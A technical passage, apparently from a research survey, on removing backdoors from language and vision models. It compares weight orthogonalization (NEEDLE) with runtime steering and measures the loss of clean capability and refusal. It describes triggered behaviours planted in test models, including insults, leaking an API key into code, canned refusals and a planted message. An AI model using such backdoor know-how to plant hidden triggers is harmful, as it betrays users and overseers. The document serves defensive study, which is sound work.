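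Random directions are a weak control here, because almost any difference between two groups of real prompts will decode to something meaningful. A stricter test would be to insert a harmless phrase into the prompts, compute the direction in the same way and check whether the words it decodes to are any less suggestive.

A direction that identifies the backdoor also doesn't necessarily control it. In the bilingual models, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the German trigger with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.95 out of 1. In the same group of runs, zeroing the candidate features reduced the switch to German by at most 2 points. For French, a similar set of features reached the same F1 score, and zeroing them reduced the switch by up to 38 points. Features in the attention and MLP outputs often detected the trigger well but were rarely useful for controlling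 the switch. Features in the residual stream worked better.

Adding the direction to clean prompts is a more direct test of control, since general damage is very unlikely to produce a specific sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues added a mean-difference direction to clean prompts, and the model wrote its planted message, "We are watching you", 99% of the time. The same direction produced the target response of a fine-tuned sentiment backdoor on 61% of clean prompts, even though subtracting it did nothing to suppress that backdoor.

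### Choosing the reference model

So far, damage has been measured against the backdoored model. But planting a backdoor can itself damage a model, and a defense may then repair some of that damage while adding its own.

Hughes and colleagues separated these effects by training a second copy of each model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models scored about the same as these clean copies on three of four benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy shifted by −7.5 to +10 points. Backdoors that switch off refusal tended to lower accuracy, and those that change the tone of answers tended to raise it.

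Some of the models had also become less safe without the trigger. With a backdoor meant to switch off refusal only when triggered, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 23% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and Gemma-3-12B complied with 45%. Hughes and colleagues then tested thousands of random tokens by adding them one at a time to harmful prompts. With the median token, Llama-3.1-8B complied 53% of the time. In a forum post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that their backdoored models are much easier to jailbreak, and that such crude attacks often leave a model that nobody would deploy.

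Comparing a defended model only with the backdoored model can distort the result, as Yang and colleagues' experiments on vision-language models show. A clean fine-tune of LLaVA-1.5-7B had a caption score of 125.2. Planting the TrojVLM backdoor lowered it to 107.7, and removing the backdoor raised it to 130.1. The defense therefore improved the backdoored model's score by 22.4 points, but about 17.5 of those points only undid the attacker's damage. On Qwen3-VL, an attack cut the score to 25, against 68 for a clean fine-tune. The score was still 25 after the defense, so the defense had no measured cost, but the model was no more usable than before.

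Kim and colleagues have no matched clean copies of their models, which leaves one of their best results hard to interpret. In the Qwen model with the year-triggered insult, their edit cut the harmful-response rate from 57.0% to 28.5%. The Qwen models with the API-key backdoor had a rate of 24.8% before the edit, so the edit may mostly have restored refusals that the insult training had weakened, a possibility that a clean copy would confirm or rule out.

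They did address a related problem with the refusal backdoor. With the original training data, the model often gave the backdoor's canned refusal to harmful requests. Some of its apparent safety would then have come from the backdoor, so removing the backdoor would have looked like a loss of safety. They therefore added safe refusals of harmful requests to the training data, with and without the trigger, which taught the model to give the canned refusal only to harmless requests.

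How a backdoor was planted may affect the measured damage from removing it. For three later insult models, including a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, Kim and colleagues added ordinary answers and safe refusals to the training data. Removing those backdoors raised the harmful-response rate by 0 to 2.5 points, compared with 5.8 points in the original "BadMagic" Gemma. The later models also differed in size or training method, so the extra data may not be the only reason for the difference.

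Applying the defense to a model that never had a backdoor separates harm from repair. There is nothing to repair, so any loss comes from the defense. Yang and colleagues did this with two models on two tasks. Three of the four scores rose slightly, and the fourth, for answering questions about images, fell from 71.0 to 66.9. They call the degradation negligible, but a drop of four points could matter to some users.

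### Reading the four outcomes

ASR and clean behavior together give four possible outcomes. The examples below come from Kim and colleagues, with scores averaged over their five benchmarks.

| Outcome | Example | ASR | Benchmark score | Interpretation and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ASR, clean behavior intact | Their edit, API-key backdoor in Gemma | 98.5% → 0% | 66.1 → 66.0 | Probably targeted removal. Check that triggered prompts get ordinary answers and that refusal is intact. |
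| Low ASR, clean behavior damaged | CROW, API-key backdoor in Gemma | 98.5% → 0% | 66.3 → 53.3 | Could be removal with side effects or just general damage. Compare with random edits of equal size. |
| High ASR, clean behavior intact | Fine-tuning on clean examples, refusal backdoor in Gemma | 100% → 100% | 63.9 → 64.7 | The defense missed the backdoor. Try another direction, layer or method. |
| High ASR, clean behavior damaged | CROW, API-key backdoor in Qwen | 99.0% → 95.5% | 69.5 → 64.5 | The defense did harm and left the backdoor in place. Check that the ASR test isn't misreading broken text, then discard the defense. |

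The second outcome is the hardest to interpret. In that example, CROW moved next-token probabilities by 0.18 nats per token on both triggered and clean prompts, which looks like general damage. But changing a single token can keep the key out of a program while hardly affecting an average over hundreds of tokens.

When an edit along a direction lowers the ASR but also harms clean behavior, random edits of the same size can usually show whether the direction matters. If they lower the ASR as much and do as much harm, the direction has no special role. If they change neither the ASR nor clean behavior, the direction carries both the backdoor and something clean behavior depends on, and a narrower edit might separate the two.

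## Experiments with permanent weight edits, compared with runtime steering

A defender who can change a model's weights can use weight orthogonalization, which builds the projection into the weights so that the model no longer writes along the backdoor direction. This avoids having to edit activations every time the model runs. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced the technique in 2024 to remove refusal from chat models. It needs no training, and editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. Kim and colleagues later adapted it to backdoors and measured the effects on clean prompts in more detail than any of the runtime studies.

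### Moving the projection into the weights

Each attention module and each MLP ends by multiplying an internal vector $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adding the result, $Wz$, to the residual stream. Weight orthogonalization replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W - b\,(b^\top W) = (I - bb^\top)\,W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Because $b$ has length one, $b^\top W' = b^\top W - b^\top W = 0$. The module's output therefore has no component along $b$, whatever $z$ is. If $b$ happened to point along the first entry of the stream, the edit would simply set the first row of $W$ to zero.

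Now let $x$ be the stream just before the module adds to it. Runtime projection just after the addition gives

$$(I - bb^\top)(x + Wz) = (I - bb^\top)\,x + W'z$$

If $x$ has no component along $b$, the first term is $x$, and the result is the same as with the edited weights. This holds at every step if the defender has removed $b$ from everything that writes to the stream, including the token embedding matrix (which supplies each token's starting vector), any positional embeddings (vectors that mark a token's place in the text), and any constant biases.

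When the defender removes a single direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream, the edited model gives the same output, apart from rounding, as the original model with that direction projected out at runtime after every write and at every token. Both methods therefore harm clean behavior equally, and the choice between them depends only on practical considerations.

If the biases are left unedited, the only component remaining along $b$ comes from their sum, because the matrices no longer write in that direction. This sum is the same for every prompt, so the edit amounts to a permanent clamp. A defender could choose the biases so that the constant matches the clean mean at each layer, but none of these studies tried that.

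### Why a partial edit is different

Kim and colleagues use a separate direction for each layer and edit only the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34. The weight edit is then no longer equivalent to runtime steering, because it stops the edited matrices from writing along the direction but doesn't remove what earlier layers have already written.

Suppose that on a triggered prompt the first 11 layers write a component of 3 along layer 12's direction, and layer 12 would add 1. Runtime projection after layer 12 would reduce the total of 4 to zero, whereas the weight edit would only stop layer 12 from adding its 1, leaving 3. This difference matters little if the later layers write most of the backdoor signal. They seem to here, since Kim and colleagues found that the signal becomes strong only from the middle layers on.

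A later layer can also write along an earlier layer's direction. For example, if the stream had only two entries and the directions were (1, 0) for layer 12 and (0.8, 0.6) for layer 13, layer 13 could still write (0.6, −0.8). This vector has no component along layer 13's direction but has a component of 0.6 along layer 12's.

On clean prompts, a partial weight edit can do less or more harm than projection. If earlier layers write 2 along $b$ and the edited layer writes nothing, projection removes the 2 and the weight edit changes nothing. If earlier layers write −2 and the edited layer writes +2, the two cancel, so projection has nothing to remove, but the weight edit deletes the +2 and leaves −2. This weakens the guarantee that Kim and colleagues get from centering the direction, because centering makes the average clean activation zero along $b$, but the average of what each layer writes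 can still be nonzero.

A smaller complication is that Gemma multiplies each entry of an MLP's output by a separate learned factor before adding the output to the stream. This can reintroduce a component along the removed direction. For example, an output of (0.8, −0.6) has no component along (0.6, 0.8), but factors of 1 and 2 turn it into (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48. Kim and colleagues allow for the rescaling in a later step that protects refusal, but not in their formula for removing the backdoor direction. Judging by the results, the edit works anyway.

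### Six backdoors in two models

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, estimates all the directions once, from the unedited model, and then edits the layers in order. At each layer, it removes the backdoor direction from both output matrices, with a slight modification to leave a set of refusal directions unchanged. It then corrects the MLP matrix for any drift in refusal caused by earlier edits. Every step is calculated directly, without training.

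NEEDLE was tested on the insult, refusal and API-key backdoors in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with the "BadMagic" trigger and the year trigger (2027 instead of 2024 for the API key). The attack success rate (ASR) was between 97.5% and 100% before the edit. The table shows the results after the edit, with capability loss as a relative percentage (negative values are gains) and KL divergence on clean prompts in nats per token.

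| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: loss | Gemma: KL | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: loss | Qwen: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0% | 0.21% | 0.05 | 2.0% | 1.57% | 0.22 |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 1.15% | 0.04 | 1.0% | −0.97% | 0.16 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 1.62% | 0.01 | 11.5% | 0.07% | 0.02 |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | −0.69% | 0.01 | 15.5% | 1.46% | 0.02 |
| API key, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 0.15% | 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.89% | 0.03 |
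| API key, year | 0.0% | 0.46% | 0.02 | 0.0% | 1.27% | 0.03 |

On average, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.5% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. The average capability loss was 0.48% in Gemma and 0.72% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues report average KL divergences of 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, but these averages exclude the API-key backdoors. With those included, the average for Qwen is about 0.08. None of the four fine-tuning defenses they compared had a lower average ASR or KL divergence in either model.

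The refusal backdoor was the hardest to remove. In Qwen with the year trigger, 31 of 200 triggered prompts still produced a refusal. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between their two aims, because the edit protects refusal directions and the backdoor's target is a refusal. False positives from the keyword test are unlikely to explain the result. The test counts some phrases that could appear in ordinary answers, such as "I do not", but it flagged only 0.5% of the answers to clean prompts.

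The test is also less prone to the problem the replicator found in Yu and colleagues' results, because it counts any answer containing "sorry" as a refusal, not just one exact sentence. It could still miss a refusal worded as "I can't help with that", and nobody has graded the full answers for quality.

### Larger models and other ways of planting the backdoor

The attacker in these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A backdoor planted this way might be unusually easy to capture with one direction per layer, so Kim and colleagues also tested models in which the attacker had trained all the weights. They tested a larger Gemma model as well. All three models had the "BadMagic" insult backdoor and an ASR of 100% before the edit.

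| Model | Training | ASR after | Capability loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | LoRA | 0.5% | −0.14% | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-4B | All weights | 5.0% | −0.01% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | All weights | 2.0% | −1.31% | 0.01 |

The method worked about as well as before and affected clean prompts even less. The change was largest for Qwen, where the KL divergence was 0.01 instead of 0.22 for the same insult and trigger. But these three models were trained on 1,500 additional ordinary answers and safe refusals, which may have taught them to separate triggered from clean prompts more sharply.

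### Which benchmarks moved most

An average loss below 1% can hide larger changes in particular skills. Taking the differences between the scores that Kim and colleagues report before and after the edit, across all 12 combinations of model and backdoor, gives the following changes in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average change | Average size of change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
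| IFEval (instruction following) | 541 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 1,319 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,172 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two benchmarks that require the model to write out an answer moved most, and the multiple-choice tests moved less.

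Much of the change in instruction-following scores could be noise. The score rose in four cases and fell in seven, and the largest fall, in Qwen with the year-triggered API key, was a net of only 24 prompts.

The drops in math scores are harder to dismiss as noise. Gemma lost 3.5 points, a net loss of 46 questions, after NEEDLE removed the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor. Even if the edit had flipped a tenth of all the answers at random, a net change that large would be about four standard deviations from zero. Qwen also lost 3.5 points after the removal of its year-triggered refusal backdoor. Removing each model's other refusal backdoor changed its math score by no more than half a point, so removing a refusal backdoor doesn't always harm math performance. The harm may depend on the direction estimated for each backdoor.

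For the API-key backdoors, Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models could still write working code. Scores on the MBPP benchmark moved by at most 1.2 points. Changes on HumanEval ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 6.7, but HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the largest gain is 11 more tasks solved.

Removing a direction slightly shortens the columns of each matrix. Kim and colleagues tried stretching them back to their original length, but this made no consistent difference. For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, it made every measure slightly worse in Gemma except KL divergence, which didn't change, and made most measures slightly better in Qwen.

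### Which layers to edit

For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in Gemma, Kim and colleagues also edited all 34 layers, in addition to the two ranges compared earlier.

| Layers edited | ASR | Capability loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3.0% | 0.21% | 0.05 |
| 1–22 | 0.0% | 3.45% | 0.21 |
| 1–34 | 0.0% | 4.05% | 0.22 |

Almost all of the extra degradation comes from editing the early layers. Adding layers 1 to 11 to the default range raises the capability loss by 3.84 points and roughly quadruples the KL divergence. Adding layers 23 to 34 to the early-to-middle range raises the capability loss by only 0.6 points and leaves the KL divergence almost the same.

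In return, editing the early layers stopped the last 6 of 200 attacks, and the harmful-response rate rose by about 2 points instead of 6. This looks like a poor trade for most uses, though a defender who cares much more about safety than capability might accept it.

The table doesn't include an edit to layers 12 to 22 alone, which would be a natural option to test. Editing layers 1 to 22 stopped every attack, so editing the later layers as well seems unnecessary. Whether editing only the middle layers would be enough is an open question.

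Editing early layers does not always do much harm to a model's performance. The original work on refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed one direction from every layer and from the embeddings. In the largest model of each of five families, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. The clearest drop was on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The paper suggests that these scores fell because the test covers topics such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a model's answers are close to refusals.

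One likely reason for the difference is how the two methods choose their directions. The refusal work tried directions from every layer and several token positions and kept the best one that met a few conditions, including that removing it changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by less than 0.1 nats. Kim and colleagues use whatever direction they find at each layer, and in the early layers, where the backdoor signal is weak, that direction may consist mostly of other things. If so, a defender could set a similar limit on clean prompts and skip any layer whose direction exceeds it. The results may also differ because refusal and backdoors differ, so this would need testing.

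### Which tokens to average

The earlier comparison of token positions covered only the last prompt token and the whole response. Kim and colleagues also estimated the direction from the first response token, and from that token together with the last prompt token. Each time, they removed the direction from layers 12 to 34 without protecting refusal. The accidental trigger rate (ATR) before the edit was 2.5% in Gemma and 4.5% in Qwen.

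| Tokens used | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: ATR | Gemma: KL | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: ATR | Qwen: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.04 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.17 |
| Last of prompt | 100% | 7.0% | 0.02 | 9.0% | 7.5% | 0.04 |
| First of response | 78.5% | 2.5% | 0.02 | 26.5% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Last of prompt and first of response | 100% | 4.5% | 0.03 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 0.07 |

In Gemma, only averaging over the whole response gives a useful direction. The other directions change the model's behavior on clean prompts less, but they hardly weaken the backdoor. This is probably because the backdoor acts throughout the response, as Kim and colleagues suggest, so an average over one or two positions misses much of it.

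On Qwen, the direction from the last prompt token left 9% of attacks working instead of 2.5%, but with about a quarter of the KL divergence. A defender who mainly wanted to preserve clean behavior might prefer it, except that the ATR rose from 4.5% to 7.5%. The rise may not reflect more insults, because the keyword list for insults also includes "I do not feel comfortable", which could come from an ordinary refusal.

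### Both kinds of edit in vision transformers

The closest comparison of weight edits with runtime steering comes from image classifiers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same models. Kim and colleagues did not compare NEEDLE with runtime steering, and the steering experiments described earlier did not include weight edits. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and its final vector determines the label.

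The experiments used 33 backdoored models from a public collection, trained on three sets of small images. The triggers included small patches, a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, and slight warping. Each trigger made the model give one particular label, the target class. For each model, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images. They then either subtracted this vector at one layer while the model ran, or permanently removed a single direction from the embedding layer and every attention and MLP output matrix.

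Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their correct label. Before any edit it averaged 2.1%.

| Image set (models) | Recovered accuracy, steering | Recovered accuracy, weight edit | ASR, weight edit | Clean accuracy, weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12) | 70.6% | 84.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (13) | 39.5% | 51.4% | 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (8) | 51.9% | 56.4% | 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% |

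The steering figures are for subtraction at all tokens. Subtracting the vector only at the CLS token recovered 21.3% on average, compared with 53.8% for all tokens and 64.7% for the weight edit. Even the weight edit fell short of clean accuracy, which averaged 82.0% after the edit. Karayalçin and colleagues note that the trigger itself could cause part of this gap, since it distorts the image.

The comparison does not show that permanent edits are inherently better. Karayalçin and colleagues steered by subtracting the direction at one layer, and deliberately did not tune the steering, while their weight edit projected the direction out at every layer. Projecting out the same direction at runtime after every write should give the same results as a complete weight edit. They also did not measure clean accuracy under steering, so we can't tell from the study which method does less harm on clean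 images.

The average clean accuracy of the edited models does not show how much accuracy they can lose on a single class. The appendix gives recall, apparently for the target class (the share of its images that the model labels correctly). In a CIFAR-100 model with a patch trigger called TrojanNN, the edit lowered recall from 90% to 0%. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%, because the class makes up 1% of the test images.

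In another model, which had a warping trigger, recall fell from 75% to 14% and precision (the share of images given the target label that belong to the class) rose from 47.5% to 93.3%. The backdoored model had been giving the target label to many clean images from other classes. The edit corrected this but made the model miss most images that did belong to the target class.

A language model could similarly lose the ability to give the backdoor's target response when that response is appropriate. General benchmarks would rarely show this, but a defender could test it directly, for example by asking the model to quote an insult in a story or to explain what the word "idiot" means.

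The weight edit clearly failed on one attack, the Hello Kitty overlay on CIFAR-100, where the trigger still worked 53.9% of the time in one model. Different image patches contain different parts of the overlaid picture, and Karayalçin and colleagues think the model detects them with different features, at least in the early layers. If so, no single direction would cover the trigger. A text trigger that depends on several phrases or on a topic might also not reduce to one direction per layer, but NEEDLE's tests used only short fixed strings.

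### Removing only what fine-tuning added

Weight orthogonalization deletes everything a matrix writes along $b$, including what the model learned before the attack. A defender who has the original pretrained weights can be more selective. Yang and colleagues apply their method for vision-language models to the fine-tuning update, $\Delta W = W_{\text{backdoored}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$. If the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, the edit is

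$$W' = W_{\text{backdoored}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

Here the projection is on the right of the matrix, so it acts on the matrix's input, not its output. $W'$ gives the same output as the pretrained model's matrix for an input that lies entirely along the suspicious directions, and the same output as the backdoored model's matrix for an input at right angles to all of them. The edit can therefore undo useful fine-tuning, but it can't remove anything the pretrained weights already did.

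To identify the suspicious directions, the method doesn't need the trigger, only a brief fine-tune of the pretrained model on 64 clean examples for comparison. The edit's effect on clean performance depends on those examples. For the BadNet attack, which uses a patch trigger, the caption score was 121.5 before the edit. It rose to 125.9 when the clean examples came from the same image set as the test, but fell to 111.8 with a different set of captioned images and to 112.0 with much shorter captions. The attack success rate was 0% in all three cases, so measuring it alone would not have shown these differences.

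A more aggressive setting can also reduce clean performance more. Yang and colleagues trained an attack to make its weight changes resemble ordinary fine-tuning. With the default threshold for suspicious directions, the ASR stayed above 91% at most attack settings. A stricter threshold brought it to 0%, but where the backdoor had still been working, the change in caption score ranged from a gain of 5.4 points to a loss of 8.5.

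### Choosing between the two in practice

The simplest advantage of a runtime edit is that the defender can switch it off. A weight edit erases $b^\top W$, and the edited matrix doesn't contain enough information to restore it, so the defender has to keep a copy of the original weights. For plain weight orthogonalization, the defender can instead store the change to each matrix, $-b\,(b^\top W)$, and add or remove it as needed. This takes only two vectors per matrix because the change is a column times a row.

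A runtime edit can be gated to apply only when a probe detects the trigger, which leaves most clean prompts unaffected. An ordinary weight edit changes the model for every prompt, so any harm to its behavior on clean prompts is always present. A weight edit could also be gated if the serving software can switch the stored vectors on and off for each request, but none of these studies tested this.

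Some runtime defenses are slower than weight edits. Yang and colleagues timed two that inspect the model's attention for each image. One increased the time per query by 50% and the other by 219%. Their own weight edit took about 50 seconds once and added no time per query, so it saved time over the first defense after 68 queries and over the second after 16.

Steering along a direction, which neither of those defenses does, takes far less arithmetic. In a model like Qwen3-4B, projecting twice in each of 36 layers takes about 370,000 multiplications per token, less than 0.01% of the roughly 4 billion the model already does. The main burden is more likely to be the need for software that allows changes to activations, which may rule out some of the fastest options.

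A weight edit is easier to redistribute than a runtime edit. The defender can publish the edited model as an ordinary file, and it will work in any software that runs the original. A runtime edit leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it protects only users who also run the extra code.

Later fine-tuning could undo either kind of edit. After weight orthogonalization, new training could make the matrices write along $b$ again. Runtime projection would still block that direction, but the backdoor could return along another one. Kim and colleagues leave relearning to future work. Yang and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning their repaired models on new poisoned examples. The attack came back more slowly than in models repaired by pruning, where 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR.

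Auditors who have $b$ and the edited weights can confirm that $b^\top W'$ is close to zero in every matrix the defender says was edited. If they also have the original weights, they can check that nothing else changed. Rounding leaves $b^\top W'$ slightly different from zero, and compressing the model to lower precision afterwards could increase the difference.

A runtime edit can also record how much it removes on each prompt. Large removals on prompts that appear clean mean that either the direction overlaps with ordinary behavior or the prompts contain an unnoticed trigger. A weight edit provides no such record, so the defender has to find these problems by testing the model's answers.

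## Measurements of lost refusal and other safety behavior

NEEDLE, the weight edit by Kim and colleagues, lowered Gemma's and Qwen's benchmark performance by less than 1% on average. Across 12 backdoored models, however, the change in the harmful-response rate ranged from a rise of 9 percentage points to a fall of 29. These results are for an edit designed to protect refusal. For the one backdoor on which Kim and colleagues tested both models without that protection, the harmful-response rate rose by 13 to 14 points.

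### Why a backdoor direction can carry refusal

A mean-difference direction contains everything that differs on average between triggered and clean prompts. If the backdoor makes the model refuse, that includes refusal. It is less obvious why the direction would also involve refusal when the backdoor makes the model insult the user. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the model produces insults and refusals partly through the same features because both take the place of the help the user asked for.

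Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes, to attempt tasks that a text model can't do, or to answer questions that are too vague. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. But adding any one of the directions to the model's activations made it refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless test prompts. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal.

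Researchers using sparse autoencoders found a core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to one or a few kinds. The refusal backdoor that Kim and colleagues studied produces a canned reply that an AI assistant lacks the capability to follow the instruction, which sounds more like "I can't" than "I won't". If "I can't" and "I won't" refusals rely on the same core features, removing the direction behind the canned reply could also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

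Removing a backdoor direction probably wouldn't eliminate a model's refusals. Projecting out the direction for a single kind of refusal usually removed fewer than a quarter of the models' refusals of harmful requests. Projecting out one direction computed from all 11 kinds together removed 70 to 87%.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of refusal directions, called cones, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions in a set are at right angles to one another, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. A defender who protects only the best-known refusal direction could therefore damage the others.

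### How much the directions overlap

Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between the backdoor direction $b$ and a refusal subspace of four directions. If the columns of $R$ are those four directions, at right angles and of length one, the cosine between $b$ and the subspace is

$$\lVert R^\top b\rVert = \sqrt{(r_1\cdot b)^2 + (r_2\cdot b)^2 + (r_3\cdot b)^2 + (r_4\cdot b)^2}$$

The table gives averages over the edited layers for the "BadMagic" trigger.

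| Backdoor | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| API key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Adding directions to a subspace can only raise the cosine, so some increase from one direction to four is automatic. But four random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space would give a cosine of only about 0.04. Going from four directions to ten raised the cosine by a further 0.03 to 0.11, less than going from one to four did.

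Squaring a cosine gives the share of the backdoor direction's squared length that lies in the subspace. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, this share is about 16% for all four refusal directions together and about 1% for the main one alone. A defender who checked only the main direction would have concluded there was almost no overlap. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen, about three quarters of the squared length lies in the subspace.

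The last figure is less certain than the others. Kim and colleagues also give a cosine of 0.73 for a refusal backdoor in Qwen and don't explain the difference. It is also unclear whether either number describes the direction they finally removed. They estimated that direction using the same response text after both versions of each prompt, which should reduce the overlap.

### The cost of ignoring the overlap

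Gemma with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor answered 47.5% of the 749 harmful requests harmfully before any defense. Kim and colleagues edited it in several ways:

| Edit | Rise in harmful-response rate | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal of the backdoor direction | 14.01 points | 5.5% |
| Protecting the main refusal direction | 11.62 points | 2.0% |
| Protecting all four, with all layers edited in one step | 7.10 points | 3.0% |
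| Protecting all four, without the correction step | 6.70 points | 2.0% |
| Full method | 5.83 points | 3.0% |

Plain removal led to about 105 more harmful responses, and the full method led to about 44 more. Protecting the main refusal direction prevented only 18 of the extra responses. This fits the overlap measurements, since most of the overlap was in the other three directions.

The last three rows differ by no more than 10 responses, so the differences could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that protecting several directions helps, but only weak evidence that the correction step does. In Qwen, plain removal of the same backdoor raised the harmful-response rate by 12.77 points, while the full method raised it by 3.96.

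Separate tests suggest that the three extra directions do affect refusal. Projecting out only these three cut Gemma's refusals of harmful requests from 95.3% to 26.6%, compared with an average of about 71% after random edits of the same size. Qwen's refusals fell from 96.1% to 59.4%, compared with about 79% after random edits. In both models, removing the three extra directions reduced refusal more than removing the main one.

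### Building the refusal subspace

To find the four directions, Kim and colleagues let the backdoored model answer harmful requests and used a classifier to label each answer as refused or compliant. They paired each refused answer with a compliant answer to a different request on a similar topic, for 100 pairs in total. They then did the following at each layer:

1. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtracted the compliant average from the refused one.
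2. They removed the part of this difference that lay along the midpoint of the two averages, and scaled the rest to length one. This gave the main refusal direction.
3. They computed the same difference for each pair separately and subtracted the overall difference. The remainders show how the contrast between refusing and complying varies from pair to pair.
4. They removed the parts of the remainders that lay along the midpoint or the main direction, and took the three directions along which the remainders were largest, using singular value decomposition (a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors).

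The extra directions may include some variation that has little to do with refusal, such as topic or wording, because the two requests in a pair are different. Protecting such a direction would not harm refusal, but it would limit how the edit can remove the backdoor.

### The protected edit

Plain weight orthogonalization removes the output along $b$ by subtracting a multiple of $b$ itself. This also changes the output along any refusal direction that overlaps with $b$. The protected edit subtracts a multiple of a different vector,

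$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

which is the part of $b$ at right angles to the refusal subspace. The new weight matrix is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The edited matrix $W'$ has both properties the defender wants. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged, because $u$ is orthogonal to every refusal direction, so $R^\top u = 0$ and $R^\top W' = R^\top W$. Its output also has no component along $b$. Since $b$ is the sum of $u$ and a part inside the refusal subspace, $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, and therefore $b^\top W' = b^\top W - b^\top W = 0$.

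Suppose the residual stream has two entries and there is one refusal direction, $r = (1, 0)$. Let the backdoor direction be $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that its cosine with refusal is 0.6. Then $u = (0, 0.8)$ and $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 0.64$. If a module would have written (2, 1), the component along $b$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The two edits give:

- Plain removal: (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The component along $b$ is now zero, but the refusal component has fallen from 2 to 0.8.
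- Protected edit: (2, 1) − (2/0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5). The refusal component is still 2, and the component along $b$ is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.

The protected edit moved the output further, by 2.5 instead of 2. In general it moves the output $1/\lVert u\rVert$ times as far as plain removal, so the difference grows as $u$ shrinks. If $b$ were (0.96, 0.28), $u$ would have a length of only 0.28, and the protected edit would turn (2, 1) into about (2, −6.9), a movement of 7.9 compared with 2.2 for plain removal. If $b$ and $r$ were identical, $u$ would be zero and the formula would fail, because no edit can both remove a component and preserve it.

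At the average overlaps that Kim and colleagues measured, the protected edit moves outputs about 9% further than plain removal does for the insult backdoor in Gemma. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen, where the cosine is 0.86, it moves them about twice as far as plain removal does.

The example also shows why protection may not prevent all the damage. Suppose a module writes (2, 0) for an ordinary harmful request, which is pure refusal. The protected edit changes this to (2, −1.5). The refusal component is intact, but the activation now has a large new component, and later layers may respond to it. This may partly explain why harmful responses still rose by almost 6 points in Gemma.

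### Correcting the drift

The protected edit guarantees that a matrix writes the same refusal components for the same input. But editing one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so the refusal components they write can change even though the guarantee holds for each matrix.

Kim and colleagues therefore edit the layers in order and correct the drift after each one. For a given token, let $h$ be the layer's output in the original backdoored model and $\bar h$ its output in the partly edited one. The drift is a list of four numbers,

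$$d = R^\top (h - \bar h)$$

The correction adds a matrix to the MLP's output weights so that the MLP writes the missing amounts. It has the form $VC$, where $C$ predicts the four numbers in $d$ from the MLP's internal vector $z$, and $V$ turns them into a change in the residual stream:

$$V = R - \frac{u\,(b^\top R)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

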